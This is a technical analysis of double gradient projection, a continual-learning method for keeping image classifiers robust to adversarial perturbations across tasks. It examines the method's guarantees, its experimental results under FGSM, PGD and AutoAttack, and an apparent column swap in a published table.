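Before the change, the best attack darkens the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the score to 1.9. After it, the best attack darkens the first two pixels and brightens the third, giving $(1.9, 0.9, 1.1)$ and a score of $1.9 + 4.5 - 5.5 = 0.9$. The network now misclassifies the altered image, although its output on the original image and its response to uniform brightness are unchanged. These worst cases are exact because every unit stays active within the budget. Here $J^2$ is the identity matrix, so the full second constraint would have forced $\Delta w$ to be zero and prevented the change.

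However, DGP uses many images, and different images activate different units. If we add a second image, $(2, 1, -1)$, on which the third unit is inactive, its summed derivative is $(1, 1, 0)$. The dot product of this vector with $\Delta w$ is 5, so DGP would now remove part of the update. The vectors from the two images together span all three directions, so the layer can no longer change at all. A larger sample therefore brings the weak guarantee closer to the full one, but leaves fewer directions in which the layer can change.

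The reply doesn't help with units whose incoming weights add up to zero. Such a unit might detect an edge by adding the pixels on one side and subtracting those on the other. A uniform brightness change doesn't affect it, so in the second layer its entry in the summed derivative is zero for every image, whichever units are active. The second constraint therefore doesn't limit the unit's outgoing weights, and only the output constraint does, even though an attacker could change the unit's value a great deal by brightening one side and darkening the other.

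Ru and colleagues measured how much input gradients change in a trained network. They took images from the first task and computed the cosine similarity between their input gradients just after that task and after each later one. With DGP, the similarity declined only slowly. This is better evidence than checking the sums alone, because it compares the full gradients and would detect the change in the example above, where the similarity would be only 0.14. However, cosine similarity ignores length. If a gradient grew tenfold without changing direction, the similarity would still be 1, but the network would be much easier to attack, because the damage a small perturbation can do grows with the gradient's length.

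### The algorithm

For each shared layer, DGP stores one pool of protected directions as the columns of a matrix $P$ and adds to the pool twice after every task.

1. Train the first task with a defence, either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.
2. Add the leading directions of the layer inputs $x^l$ for a sample of its images to $P$, as GPM does, up to an energy threshold $\alpha_1$.
3. Compute the summed derivatives $s^l$ for the sample, working upwards from the first layer. Subtract the part that $P$ covers, including the directions from step 2, apply SVD, and add the leading directions up to a second threshold, $\alpha_2$.
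4. Give the next task a new first layer and train with the same defence, replacing each shared layer's weight gradient $G$ with $G - G P P^\top$. Then go back to step 2.

Training therefore needs only one projection per step, as in GPM, but onto a smaller free space. The projection does not apply to the first layers or to the separate output layers that each task has on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. Ru and colleagues give the same projection formula, but their weight matrices have one column per unit, so the correct form is $G - P P^\top G$. They train with plain gradient descent, which avoids the leaks that Adam causes.

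They set the thresholds as follows. The sample was 300 images on the MNIST sequences and 100 on the others.

| Sequence | $\alpha_1$, GPM | $\alpha_1$, DGP | $\alpha_2$, DGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rotated MNIST | 0.95 to 0.99, by layer | same as GPM | 0.999 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.97, plus 0.003 per task | same as GPM | 0.996 |
| Split miniImageNet | 0.985, plus 0.003 per task | 0.96 | 0.996 |

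On MNIST and CIFAR-100, DGP uses the same output threshold as GPM and also protects the gradient directions, so the comparison isolates the effect of this second constraint fairly well. On miniImageNet, DGP has a lower output threshold than GPM as well, which leaves it more room for new tasks. A difference between the two methods there could come from either the lower threshold or the second constraint.

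### Convolutional layers and batch normalisation

For a convolutional layer, the full matrix that maps one set of feature maps to the next is large and mostly zeros, so DGP avoids building it. Because convolution is linear, DGP can arrange the summed derivative in the shape of an image and pass it through the layer in the usual way. Multiplying the result by the slopes of the later operations in the block gives the summed derivative for the next layer.

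DGP cuts the summed derivatives into filter-sized patches before SVD, as GPM does with layer inputs, so that the projection can apply the resulting directions to the filters.

Batch normalisation normally uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others. In evaluation mode it uses stored averages, and its slope for each channel is then a constant, $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\gamma$ is a learned factor, $\sigma^2$ the stored variance and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Ru and colleagues learn $\gamma$ on the first task and then freeze it. The guarantee also requires the stored mean and variance to stay fixed, because changing either would alter the outputs on old tasks, and changing the variance would also rescale the gradients.

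### When the pool fills up

Ru and colleagues suspect that DGP learns less well than GPM on clean CIFAR-100 images because of the extra directions it stores. When a layer's pool is full, they apply SVD to the matrix of stored directions and keep only enough directions to reach a third threshold, $\alpha_3$, which is 0.99 on CIFAR-100 and 0.996 elsewhere.

This step seems unable to pick out the least important directions. As in GPM, all the stored directions are orthonormal, so the singular values of a full pool are all 1. SVD therefore can't rank the directions, and which ones it drops is essentially arbitrary. The step also frees very little space. In a layer with 256 inputs, a threshold of 0.996 keeps 255 directions and releases one. In the 2,048-input layer of the CIFAR-100 network, a threshold of 0.99 releases 20. SGP's importance values would give a meaningful ranking, but DGP doesn't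 store them.

### Memory and computing time

Ru and colleagues say DGP uses twice as much memory and computing time as GPM because it runs SVD twice per task. For $n$ samples and a layer with $m$ features, the extra SVD takes on the order of $n m \min(n, m)$ operations. Computing time probably doubles only for the memory update, since each training step still uses a single projection. In the original GPM experiments on CIFAR-100, this update took a small part of the total time, so doubling it would add little.

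The defence itself is likely to take more time, because the gradient penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that each batch took about 2.5 times as long as in ordinary training on their vision transformer.

Krukowski and colleagues, whose own method generates a separate set of weights for each task, object that DGP is impractical for large data sets and modern architectures because it has to store large amounts of gradient information per task. This is only partly right, because DGP stores directions instead of gradients, and a layer with $m$ inputs can have at most $m$ of them, however many tasks or images there are. For the MNIST network, the pools can hold at most about 131,000 numbers, far fewer than the 2 million weights in the separate first layers.

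The objection is stronger for wide layers, because the maximum size of a pool grows with the square of the layer's width. In the CIFAR-100 network, full pools would hold about 4.6 million numbers, nearly as many as the network has weights.

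## What an unchanged gradient guarantees against a bounded attack

Double projection is designed to keep the scores and input gradients on old images the same while the network learns new tasks. But an attacker uses copies of those images altered by up to $\epsilon$. Whether robustness survives therefore depends on how much the scores can change on any copy within that distance.

### The half-margin condition

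Let $f_k(z)$ be the network's score for class $k$ on input $z$, and let $y$ be the correct class of an old image $x$. The robust margin is the smallest lead of the correct class over any other, taken over all inputs within the budget:

$$M = \min_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{j \ne y}\; \left(f_y(z) - f_j(z)\right).$$

If $M$ is positive, no attack within the budget succeeds. Suppose training on a new task turns $f$ into $f'$ and moves no score by more than $\Delta$ on any input within the budget. Then for every such input $z$ and every wrong class $j$,

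$$f'_y(z) - f'_j(z) \;\ge\; \left(f_y(z) - \Delta\right) - \left(f_j(z) + \Delta\right) \;\ge\; M - 2\Delta.$$

The image therefore stays robust if $\Delta < M/2$. The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which the correct score falls by $\Delta$ while a rival rises by $\Delta$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since raising every score by 10 violates it without changing any decision.

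The three-pixel network from the previous section shows why checking the change only at $x$ is not enough. Its threshold of 1 is equivalent to a rival class with a constant score of 1, and its lowest score before the update was 1.9, so $M = 0.9$. The update doesn't change the score at $x$, but it changes the score by up to 1 at other points within the attack budget, which is more than half the margin.

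### SHIELD's theorem

Krukowski and colleagues state a similar condition for their method, SHIELD. It passes the whole box of allowed inputs through the network and computes a lower and an upper limit for every score. The certified margin $M_{\text{cert}}$ is the correct class's lower limit minus the highest upper limit among the others. It can't exceed $M$, so a positive value proves robustness. According to their Theorem 3.1, the certificate for $x$ survives a change $h$ in the weights $\theta$ if

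$$\|f(x;\theta+h) - f(x;\theta)\|_\infty \le \tfrac{1}{2} M_{\text{cert}}.$$

The left side measures the change only at the clean image. The proof in the supplement widens the old limits by this amount and then treats them as limits for the new network over the whole box. The widened limits hold at $x$ but may not hold for the other inputs in the box. The three-pixel network is a counterexample. Its interval limits are exact, so its certified margin is 0.9, and its score on the clean image doesn't change, yet it loses its robustness.

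The argument for robustness would hold if the largest score change over the whole box were strictly less than half the margin. Even then, the certificate could fail, because the interval limits depend on the weights and can widen even when the scores barely change.

The supplement also reports that 97.70% of samples on permuted MNIST, 95.63% on rotated MNIST and 99.00% on split CIFAR-100 met the condition after training. Krukowski and colleagues again measured the change at the clean image, so these figures are evidence that scores on clean images stayed stable, not that the certificates still hold. They check the certificates directly in a separate test on permuted MNIST by recomputing the limits with the final weights.

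### Exact projection fixes one linear piece

Output projection, as in GPM, keeps the network's output unchanged at each stored image but does not limit how much it changes elsewhere within the attack budget. The strict form of double projection, which requires $\Delta W^l J^l = 0$ as well as $\Delta W^l x^l = 0$, also keeps the gradient at each stored image unchanged, which constrains the output change near that image.

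A ReLU network computes a single linear function for as long as no unit switches on or off. The inputs that activate the same units as $x$ form the linear piece around $x$. For any $z$ in this piece, the input to layer $l$ is $x^l(z) = x^l + J^l(z-x)$, so an update that meets both constraints gives

$$\Delta W^l x^l(z) = \Delta W^l x^l + \Delta W^l J^l (z-x) = 0.$$

Each old task keeps its own first layer, so the second layer receives the same input as before. Its output on $z$ therefore stays the same, as does the output of each later layer, up to the scores. Every unit also receives its old value, so the edges of the piece don't move. The scores then stay the same throughout the piece, and if it contains every input the attack budget allows, any positive margin remains.

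With the summed constraint that Ru and colleagues use in their experiments, and no biases, this holds only on a two-dimensional slice of the piece, which consists of scaled or uniformly brightened copies of the image.

Outside the piece, even the strict constraints can allow the score to change by any amount. Take a two-pixel image, $(1, 0.9)$, and two first-layer units, $\text{ReLU}(p_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(p_2 - p_1)$. The second unit is inactive, so it contributes nothing to the layer input or to the derivatives, and both constraints leave its outgoing weight free. Suppose a new task lowers that weight from 0 to −20, while the first unit's outgoing weight stays at 1. The score on the image is still 1, and its gradient is the same. But with a budget of 0.1, an attacker can change the image to $(0.9, 1.0)$, where the score used to be 0.9 and is now $0.9 - 20 \times 0.1 = -1.1$. Other stored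 images may activate the second unit and so restrict its weight.

### How far away the nearest edge is

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, derive the distance from an image to the edge of its piece. If $h_i(x)$ is the value that unit $i$ receives before its ReLU, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is

$$d(x) = \min_i \frac{|h_i(x)|}{\|\nabla_x h_i(x)\|_1}.$$

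In the two-pixel example, the second unit receives −0.1 and its gradient is $(-1, 1)$, so the edge is 0.05 away, half the budget.

With many units, at least one is usually close to switching. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports that in fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, the distance to the nearest edge stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units throughout training. The MNIST network that Ru and colleagues use has 512 ReLU units, which would put the nearest edge between 0.0008 and 0.003 away. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that is less than one pixel level, while the AutoAttack budget in their MNIST tests is 20 levels. This comparison favors the method, because Hanin and Rolnick measured Euclidean distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance can't be larger.

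*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) reports the distances for a four-layer MNIST network and two networks trained with a penalty meant to enlarge the pieces. The penalty pushes each unit's value away from zero and shrinks its gradient. The table gives these Euclidean distances in pixel levels, assuming the usual scale of 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Median distance | Largest distance |
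|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.15 levels | 2.3 levels |
| With penalty | 98% | 2.3 levels | 27 levels |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 7.6 levels | 111 levels |

Under ordinary training, no test image had a piece large enough for a budget of 20 levels. Even with the stronger penalty, at least three quarters of the test images were within 15.4 levels of an edge.

For the CIFAR-100 network, the budget is smaller, at 2 levels, but the network has about 43,000 ReLU units. If Hanin and Rolnick's range also held for this network, the budget would be at least 200 times the distance to the nearest edge. This is a rough estimate because they measured the range only on fully connected networks.

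Successful attacks also tend to lie further away than the nearest edge of the piece. Croce and colleagues counted the test images for which they could prove that the smallest successful perturbation stays inside the piece. In fully connected networks with ordinary training, these made up 0.02% of images on MNIST and at most 1.12% on traffic signs. Training networks to have larger pieces raised the traffic-sign figure to 99.97% in one network, but in convolutional networks the figure stayed below 0.1% on every data set they tested.

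None of these measurements come from networks trained with DGP, and robust networks may have larger pieces. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) repeats earlier experiments in which the number of pieces near the training data fell, and robustness rose, long after the network had fitted its data. Ru and colleagues train for only ten epochs per MNIST task, so their networks may never reach that stage. The paper also proves that the density of edges near the data gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies there. A low density therefore implies a gently sloping function, but a gently sloping function can still have many edges.

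### Curvature beyond the piece

Small pieces would do little harm if the gradient hardly changed from one to the next. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that a network with random weights is very likely to be almost linear over a fairly large region, even though its gradient can jump at every edge. (The paper uses this to show that such networks have adversarial examples, so being nearly linear doesn't make a network robust.)

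One can extend the guarantee to nearly linear networks. Let $\gamma_k$ be the largest gap, within the budget, between score $k$ and its linear approximation at $x$, and let $\gamma'_k$ be the same gap after the new task. If the score and gradient at $x$ haven't changed, both networks have the same linear approximation, so

$$|f'_k(z) - f_k(z)| \le \gamma_k + \gamma'_k.$$

Robustness survives if this sum is below $M/2$ for every class. DGP doesn't limit $\gamma'_k$, which depends on the new weights.

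Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the same gap for the loss and prove that

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

Exact double projection holds the first term on the right constant but does not constrain the second. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Qin and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was around 10 after adversarial training with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. The bound can therefore be useful when $\gamma$ is 0.1, but when $\gamma$ is 10 it is too loose to guarantee a correct answer.

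An earlier analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, shows how much a fixed gradient leaves open. They approximate the loss around an image by a quadratic function. Let $g$ be its gradient, $\nu$ its largest curvature, and $c$ the rise in loss needed for a mistake. The smallest successful perturbation $r^*$ then satisfies

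$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right),$$

with equality when the gradient points along the direction of largest curvature. With $\|g\| = c = 1$, the bound is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and 0.25 when $\nu = 24$. So a new task could leave the loss and its gradient exactly as they were and still let an attacker succeed with a quarter of the perturbation.

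Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether low curvature makes a network robust. They trained a network to keep the loss gradient similar between an image and a nearby point, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Much of the robustness in this experiment therefore came from low curvature, which DGP doesn't preserve. Qin and colleagues penalised both terms of their bound and reached 52.8% under their strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training of the same network.

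If curvature were also limited, an unchanged gradient would give a guarantee against a bounded attack. Suppose no score's gradient changes by more than $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance before the new task, or $L'$ after it. Then the new task changes each score at distance $r$ by at most $(L + L')r^2/2$, and the gap between two scores by at most twice that. A budget of 2/255 on a CIFAR image allows a Euclidean distance of 0.43, so a robust margin of 1 would stay positive if $L + L'$ were below about 5.3. At 20/255 on MNIST, $L + L'$ would have to be below about 0.21.

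*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes limits of this kind layer by layer, uses them to certify a radius around each image, and proposes penalising them during training. These limits require smooth activation functions, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps at every edge, so no finite $L$ exists. To use them, DGP would need a different activation function and some way to keep $L'$ low on old images while training on new ones.

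### Discarded directions and unseen images

The exact argument also assumes that the projection removes every old direction, but DGP's truncated SVD leaves the weakest ones unprotected. Its thresholds are set in terms of energy, which is squared length. At the thresholds DGP starts with on split CIFAR-100, the unprotected part can have about 17% of the typical length of a layer input and about 6% of the typical length of a summed derivative. Updates along the unprotected directions let the scores on stored images drift. They can also switch units that were close to switching, which moves the edges of the piece.

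A bigger gap is that DGP stores directions from only 100 to 300 training images per task, while robust accuracy is measured on test images. In the ordinarily trained network from *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, all 10,000 test images lay in different linear pieces. If DGP's networks are similar, the pieces around those training images probably contain no test images, so the linear-piece guarantee probably covers none of the inputs in the robustness tests.

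Test images, clean or attacked, still gain some protection where their layer inputs overlap with the protected subspace. One could measure this by attacking test images and calculating what share of their layer inputs falls outside that subspace. This measurement would relate more closely to the half-margin condition than a comparison of gradients on clean images.

### A smooth gradient without a margin

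The half-margin condition also requires a positive margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness. If a defence works only through gradient masking, the model has no robustness for DGP to preserve, even if DGP preserves the masking perfectly.

This is a particular concern for the tests with adversarial training, because Ru and colleagues train on one-step examples, and one-step training gave Qin and colleagues some of their most nonlinear networks. Qin and colleagues used a different data set and network, so their results may not carry over. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty on $\gamma$ to prevent "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks during adversarial training.

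*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared two small networks trained on clothing images with PGD examples, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. During an attack with a budget of 0.1, their average losses ended close together, at 0.388 and 0.440 respectively. The network trained at 0.1 had a much steadier gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.76 between successive gradients at the first step, compared with 0.20 for the network trained at 0.2. But at an attack budget of 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 8.35%, compared with 68.24% for the other.

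Durgule concludes that smooth loss curves and steady gradients don't measure robustness. The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests, because the loss curves come from the smaller attack budget, where the two networks were about equally robust (73.0% and 75.3%). The evidence still shows that a network can have a steady gradient within one budget and fail at twice that.

### Building the protected subspace from attacked images

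A natural extension of DGP is to attack the stored images when a task ends and also protect the layer inputs of the attacked copies. With exact projection, the network's scores on those copies would never change, so any correctly classified copy would stay correctly classified.

But an attacker can compute a new attack after the update. In the three-pixel network, the worst attack before the update darkens the first pixel and gives $(1.9, 1, 1)$. Even if we protect this attacked copy too, the projection still allows the update $(0, 5, -5)$ because the dot product of the two is zero. The new network still fails on $(1.9, 0.9, 1.1)$.

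Attacks from random starting points would help, because they also vary the other two pixels. A copy such as $(1.9, 1.06, 0.97)$ has a dot product of 0.45 with the update, so the projection would remove part of the update. But three such copies generally span all three directions, so the layer can learn nothing more.

The same trade-off arises in larger networks. Within one linear piece, the layer inputs are linear in the pixels, so for a 784-pixel image, 785 copies in general position would fix the scores throughout the piece. If the attack budget covers many pieces, enough copies would be needed in each. Protecting every layer input an attacker could produce would meet the half-margin condition with $\Delta = 0$, but it would probably use up nearly all the directions in which the shared layers can still learn. Protecting a smaller set of attacked copies would leave more directions for learning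 and might well improve robustness in practice, but it would guarantee the scores only on those copies and on other inputs whose layer inputs lie in the span of the copies' layer inputs at every shared layer.

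## Results under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The guarantee for a linear piece probably covers none of the test images, so the case for DGP rests on experiments. Ru and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks in a row, attacked test images from all ten, and compared DGP with seven other training methods. Under AutoAttack, DGP came first on all four task sequences. Its lead over GPM is large on handwritten digits and small on CIFAR-100, and its lead on miniImageNet may have little to do with robustness.

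### Set-up and final scores

Two of the task sequences use MNIST digits, one with shuffled pixels and the other with rotated images. Both use a fully connected network with two hidden layers. Split CIFAR-100 has ten classes per task and uses an AlexNet-type network. Split miniImageNet has five classes per task and uses a variant of ResNet-18. Every method has a separate first layer for each task.

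The baselines are training without protection, GPM, GEM, A-GEM, OGD, Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) and Synaptic Intelligence (SI). Ru and colleagues combined each method with the same defence. Their main results use the gradient penalty, with a strength of 50 on the digits and 1 on the photographs, and they also ran tests with adversarial training. Each score is an average over five runs.

The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack after the tenth task, with the gradient penalty as the defence.

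| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.1% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| EWC | 39.4% | 45.1% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| GEM | 12.1% | 11.9% | 21.2% | 22.3% |
| GPM | 70.4% | 68.8% | 34.4% | 26.3% |
| DGP | 81.6% | 81.6% | 36.6% | 32.1% |

SI, A-GEM and OGD scored below 21% on every sequence. Guessing would score 20% on miniImageNet and 10% on the others. OGD may have been at a disadvantage on the digits, because large learning rates hurt its performance and Ru and colleagues trained it at 50 times the rate its inventors used. The miniImageNet scores are approximate, because Krukowski and colleagues read them off a graph that Ru and colleagues published.

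The two MNIST columns may not be independent. A-GEM has the same AutoAttack accuracy (14.1%) and BWT (−69 points) on both sequences, and OGD's figures also match across the two (19.7% and −72 points). DGP and the unprotected network each have the same accuracy on both sequences as well. These matches could be a coincidence or a copying error. DGP's lead on rotated MNIST doesn't depend on the AutoAttack results alone, though, because it also beat GPM there under PGD (82.6% against 71.5%) and FGSM (78.6% against 65.9%).

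### How much the second projection adds

Most of the retained robustness comes from ordinary output projection. On permuted MNIST, GPM raises AutoAttack accuracy from 14.1% to 70.4%, and DGP's second projection adds 11.2 points. GPM therefore accounts for 83% of DGP's gain over no protection, compared with 92% on CIFAR-100.

A higher final score can mean that a network forgot less or that it was more robust to begin with. ACC and BWT together can separate the two, because the average accuracy just after learning each task is

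$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{i,i} = \text{ACC} - \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}.$$

On permuted MNIST under AutoAttack, the three networks were about equally robust to each new task's attacks, at 82.5% for DGP, 80.3% for GPM and 81.6% for the unprotected network. Later training lowered robustness on the earlier tasks by 1 point for DGP, 11 points for GPM and 75 points for the unprotected network. Clean accuracy was almost the same for DGP and GPM (97.6% and 97.2%), so better retention of the digits doesn't explain DGP's lead. These results are the best evidence that the second projection preserves robustness.

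The CIFAR-100 results give much weaker support. DGP led by 2.2 points under AutoAttack, with a BWT of −12 points, compared with −13 for GPM. Under PGD, DGP forgot much less (−9 points compared with −17), but it had been less robust just after learning, so its final lead was only 2.6 points. The published table doesn't give the spread between runs, and leads this small could be due to chance.

On miniImageNet, DGP leads by 8.0 points on clean images (44.8% against 36.8%) and by 5.8 points under AutoAttack. AutoAttack makes each network misclassify about 28% of the images it otherwise gets right. DGP therefore seems to have learned or remembered more on this sequence, without being more robust on the images it classifies correctly. Its lower output threshold on this sequence could explain the higher accuracy without the second projection.

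### Small budgets and a weak PGD

The attacks had different budgets, given here in pixel levels out of 255.

| Sequence | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rotated MNIST | 25 | 40, in steps of 2 | 20 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 4 | 4, in steps of 1 | 2 |
| Split miniImageNet | 2 | 4, in steps of 1 | 2 |

On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack budget is 2 levels, a quarter of the 8 that *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes as typical. That paper tests its own networks at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, which shows how quickly robustness falls as the budget grows. Ru and colleagues report only one budget per attack, so DGP's advantage is established only for fairly mild attacks.

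The paper ranks AutoAttack as the strongest attack, followed by PGD and then FGSM. The scores can't confirm this order because the attacks used different budgets, but they do show that PGD was weaker than its budget suggests. On permuted MNIST, DGP's accuracy was 75.8% under FGSM at 25 levels and 81.2% under PGD at 40. Any image that FGSM altered by up to 25 levels is also within PGD's budget of 40, so DGP's true robust accuracy at 40 levels can't be above 75.8%. PGD must therefore have missed successful attacks on at least 5% of the test images.

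One possible reason is gradient masking, and another is that PGD took too few steps. Krukowski and colleagues used 100 steps in their own tests and note that Ru and colleagues don't specify how many they used. Ten steps of 2 levels each, starting from the clean image, could change a pixel by at most 20 levels, which is AutoAttack's budget. That would fit DGP's almost identical scores under PGD and AutoAttack (81.2% and 81.6%). Too few steps is a less likely explanation for CIFAR-100, where four steps are enough to use the whole budget. PGD still did less damage there at 4 levels (leaving DGP with 39.2%) than AutoAttack did at 2 (36.6%).

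AutoAttack's scores are the most reliable of the three. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* argues that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate them, since one of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients. But AutoAttack is a standard package, and Ru and colleagues didn't design an attack specifically against DGP. This matters less than it would for a defence that randomises or cleans up its inputs, because DGP changes only the training, which leaves an ordinary network whose exact gradients an attacker can compute at test time. A tailored attack might still find more adversarial images, for instance by starting from images that fool a GPM network trained on the same tasks, so the AutoAttack scores are upper limits on robust accuracy.

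### Why GEM collapses under AutoAttack

On permuted MNIST under PGD, GEM was slightly more accurate than GPM, at 75.5% against 72.9%. Under AutoAttack, with half the budget, GEM's accuracy fell to 12.1%, while GPM's was 70.4%. GEM hadn't forgotten how to classify the digits, since it still got 96.4% of clean images right. On rotated MNIST, its accuracy fell from 76.5% under PGD to 11.9% under AutoAttack.

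Every adversarial image that AutoAttack found against GEM was also within PGD's larger budget, so PGD missed successful attacks on at least 63% of the test images. Too few steps can't fully explain this, because PGD came within 3 points of AutoAttack on both GPM and DGP with the same settings. GEM's gradients must have been less useful for finding attacks than those of GPM and DGP, so this is probably gradient masking.

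The masking seems to have developed during later tasks. By the formula above, GEM's average accuracy just after learning a task was 83.6% under PGD and 77.8% under AutoAttack, a difference of about 6 points. By the end of training, the difference had grown to 63 points. So GEM's networks had real robustness at first and lost nearly all of it, but tests with only FGSM and PGD would have shown a loss of 9 points.

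One possible reason is that GEM's constraints only stop the loss from rising on stored images, and Ru and colleagues stored 200 per task. Training could make the loss around other old images steep and irregular without violating any constraint. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in networks that replay stored images during adversarial training. With few stored images, the network overfits them, which biases the gradients that the attack follows. As evidence, the paper shows that storing 5,120 images instead of 200 made the network's gradients more like those of a robust network trained on all tasks at once.

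That evidence applies only indirectly to GEM, which uses stored images to constrain updates and doesn't train on them. Two networks can also have different gradients without either one misleading an attacker. A small memory isn't enough to cause the collapse, because GEM had the same 200 images per task on CIFAR-100 and showed no such gap (19.4% under PGD and 21.2% under AutoAttack).

Ru and colleagues report only a combined score for AutoAttack, but separate scores for its four parts would narrow down the cause. Habibi and colleagues explain that the first part improves on PGD by adjusting the step size as it goes and adding momentum. If that part alone defeated GEM, PGD's fixed small steps were probably getting stuck. If only the second part succeeded, the likely cause would be very large output scores, because that part's loss doesn't depend on their scale. If only the gradient-free part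 succeeded, that would suggest the gradients were useless to an attacker.

### Two columns that look swapped

In the CIFAR-100 table, all eight methods have higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images. The unprotected network, for example, scores 46.5% under FGSM and 19.4% on clean images. FGSM changes an image to raise the loss on its correct label, so it is hard to see how the attack could more than double accuracy.

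Krukowski and colleagues assume that this was a mistake. When they reprint the table, they swap the two accuracy columns but leave the clean BWT column unchanged. The formula for accuracy just after learning can show whether this correction is right. The table below applies the formula to the figures as Ru and colleagues printed them, with BWT in points.

| Method | "FGSM": ACC, BWT | Just after learning | "Original samples": ACC, BWT | Just after learning |
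|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.5%, −25 | 69.0% | 19.4%, −49 | 63.5% |
| EWC | 56.8%, −15 | 70.3% | 30.5%, −35 | 62.0% |
| GEM | 60.6%, −11 | 70.5% | 47.7%, −13 | 59.4% |
| GPM | 58.2%, −16 | 72.6% | 53.7%, −10 | 62.7% |
| DGP | 67.2%, −6 | 72.6% | 48.0%, −13 | 59.7% |

The FGSM and clean labels in Krukowski and colleagues' table are probably swapped, for both accuracy and BWT. Just after learning, all eight methods have 69% to 73% accuracy under the FGSM label and 59% to 64% under the clean label, and the higher range is the plausible one for clean images. Each BWT seems to belong with the accuracy printed beside it, because networks of the same design should do about equally well on a task they have just learned. If only the accuracies were swapped, clean accuracy just after learning would range from 67% for GPM to 91% for the unprotected network, which is hard to believe. With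 the labels corrected, DGP's clean BWT would be −6 points, not the listed −13.

The text of the original paper supports the labels as printed. Ru and colleagues write that DGP is slightly worse than GPM on clean CIFAR-100 images, which fits the printed figures (48.0% against 53.7%). With the labels exchanged, DGP would be 9 points better. They also cite a graph of clean accuracy, so if the labels are wrong, either the graph is mislabelled too or they wrote the passage from the table. Both are possible if the mix-up happened when they saved the results. The arithmetic seems to me stronger evidence than the wording, but only the original data could settle the question.

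Exchanging the labels leaves the AutoAttack and PGD scores unchanged but affects how DGP's CIFAR-100 results should be interpreted. As printed, AutoAttack defeats 24% of the clean images that DGP gets right and 36% of those that GPM gets right, so DGP's predictions are more robust. With the labels exchanged, the figures are 46% for DGP and 41% for GPM, and DGP's small lead under AutoAttack comes entirely from better clean accuracy. The exchange would also remove the loss of clean accuracy that Ru and colleagues attribute to DGP's extra protected directions.

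### Whether steadier gradients explain the result

The cosine similarity between old and new input gradients declined only slowly under DGP, so the second projection seems to steady the gradients, even though it constrains only their sums. Ru and colleagues measured this similarity on images from the first task, which has the most training after it, so the test is fairly demanding.

A high cosine similarity can still hide large changes in the gradients of individual images, because the gradients are flattened into a single vector before they are compared, and the images with the largest gradients dominate the result. If one image has a gradient of length 10 that stays the same and another has a gradient of length 1 that reverses, the cosine similarity of the combined vectors is $(100-1)/(100+1) = 0.98$.

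Steady gradients and lasting robustness could also have a common cause. DGP protects more directions than GPM, so later tasks can change the shared weights less, and that alone would tend to preserve both. A fair control would be GPM with its threshold set high enough to store as many directions as DGP. If DGP still kept more robustness, the gain would have to come from which directions it protects. Ru and colleagues compare the methods at only one threshold setting for each sequence, so their results don't rule out a common cause. Measuring GEM's input gradients on the digits would be a useful second check, because if the hypothesis is right, they should have changed a great deal as GEM's robustness collapsed.

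### When a defence makes forgetting worse

Several baselines retained very little of the earlier tasks, even on clean images. On permuted MNIST with the gradient penalty, SI's clean accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 36.8% without any protection against forgetting, and OGD and A-GEM stayed below 50%. Ru and colleagues suspect that the penalty is incompatible with these methods. Poor tuning could also explain the scores, particularly for OGD, which used a high learning rate. Running the methods without the penalty would show which explanation is right, but the tables include only runs with it.

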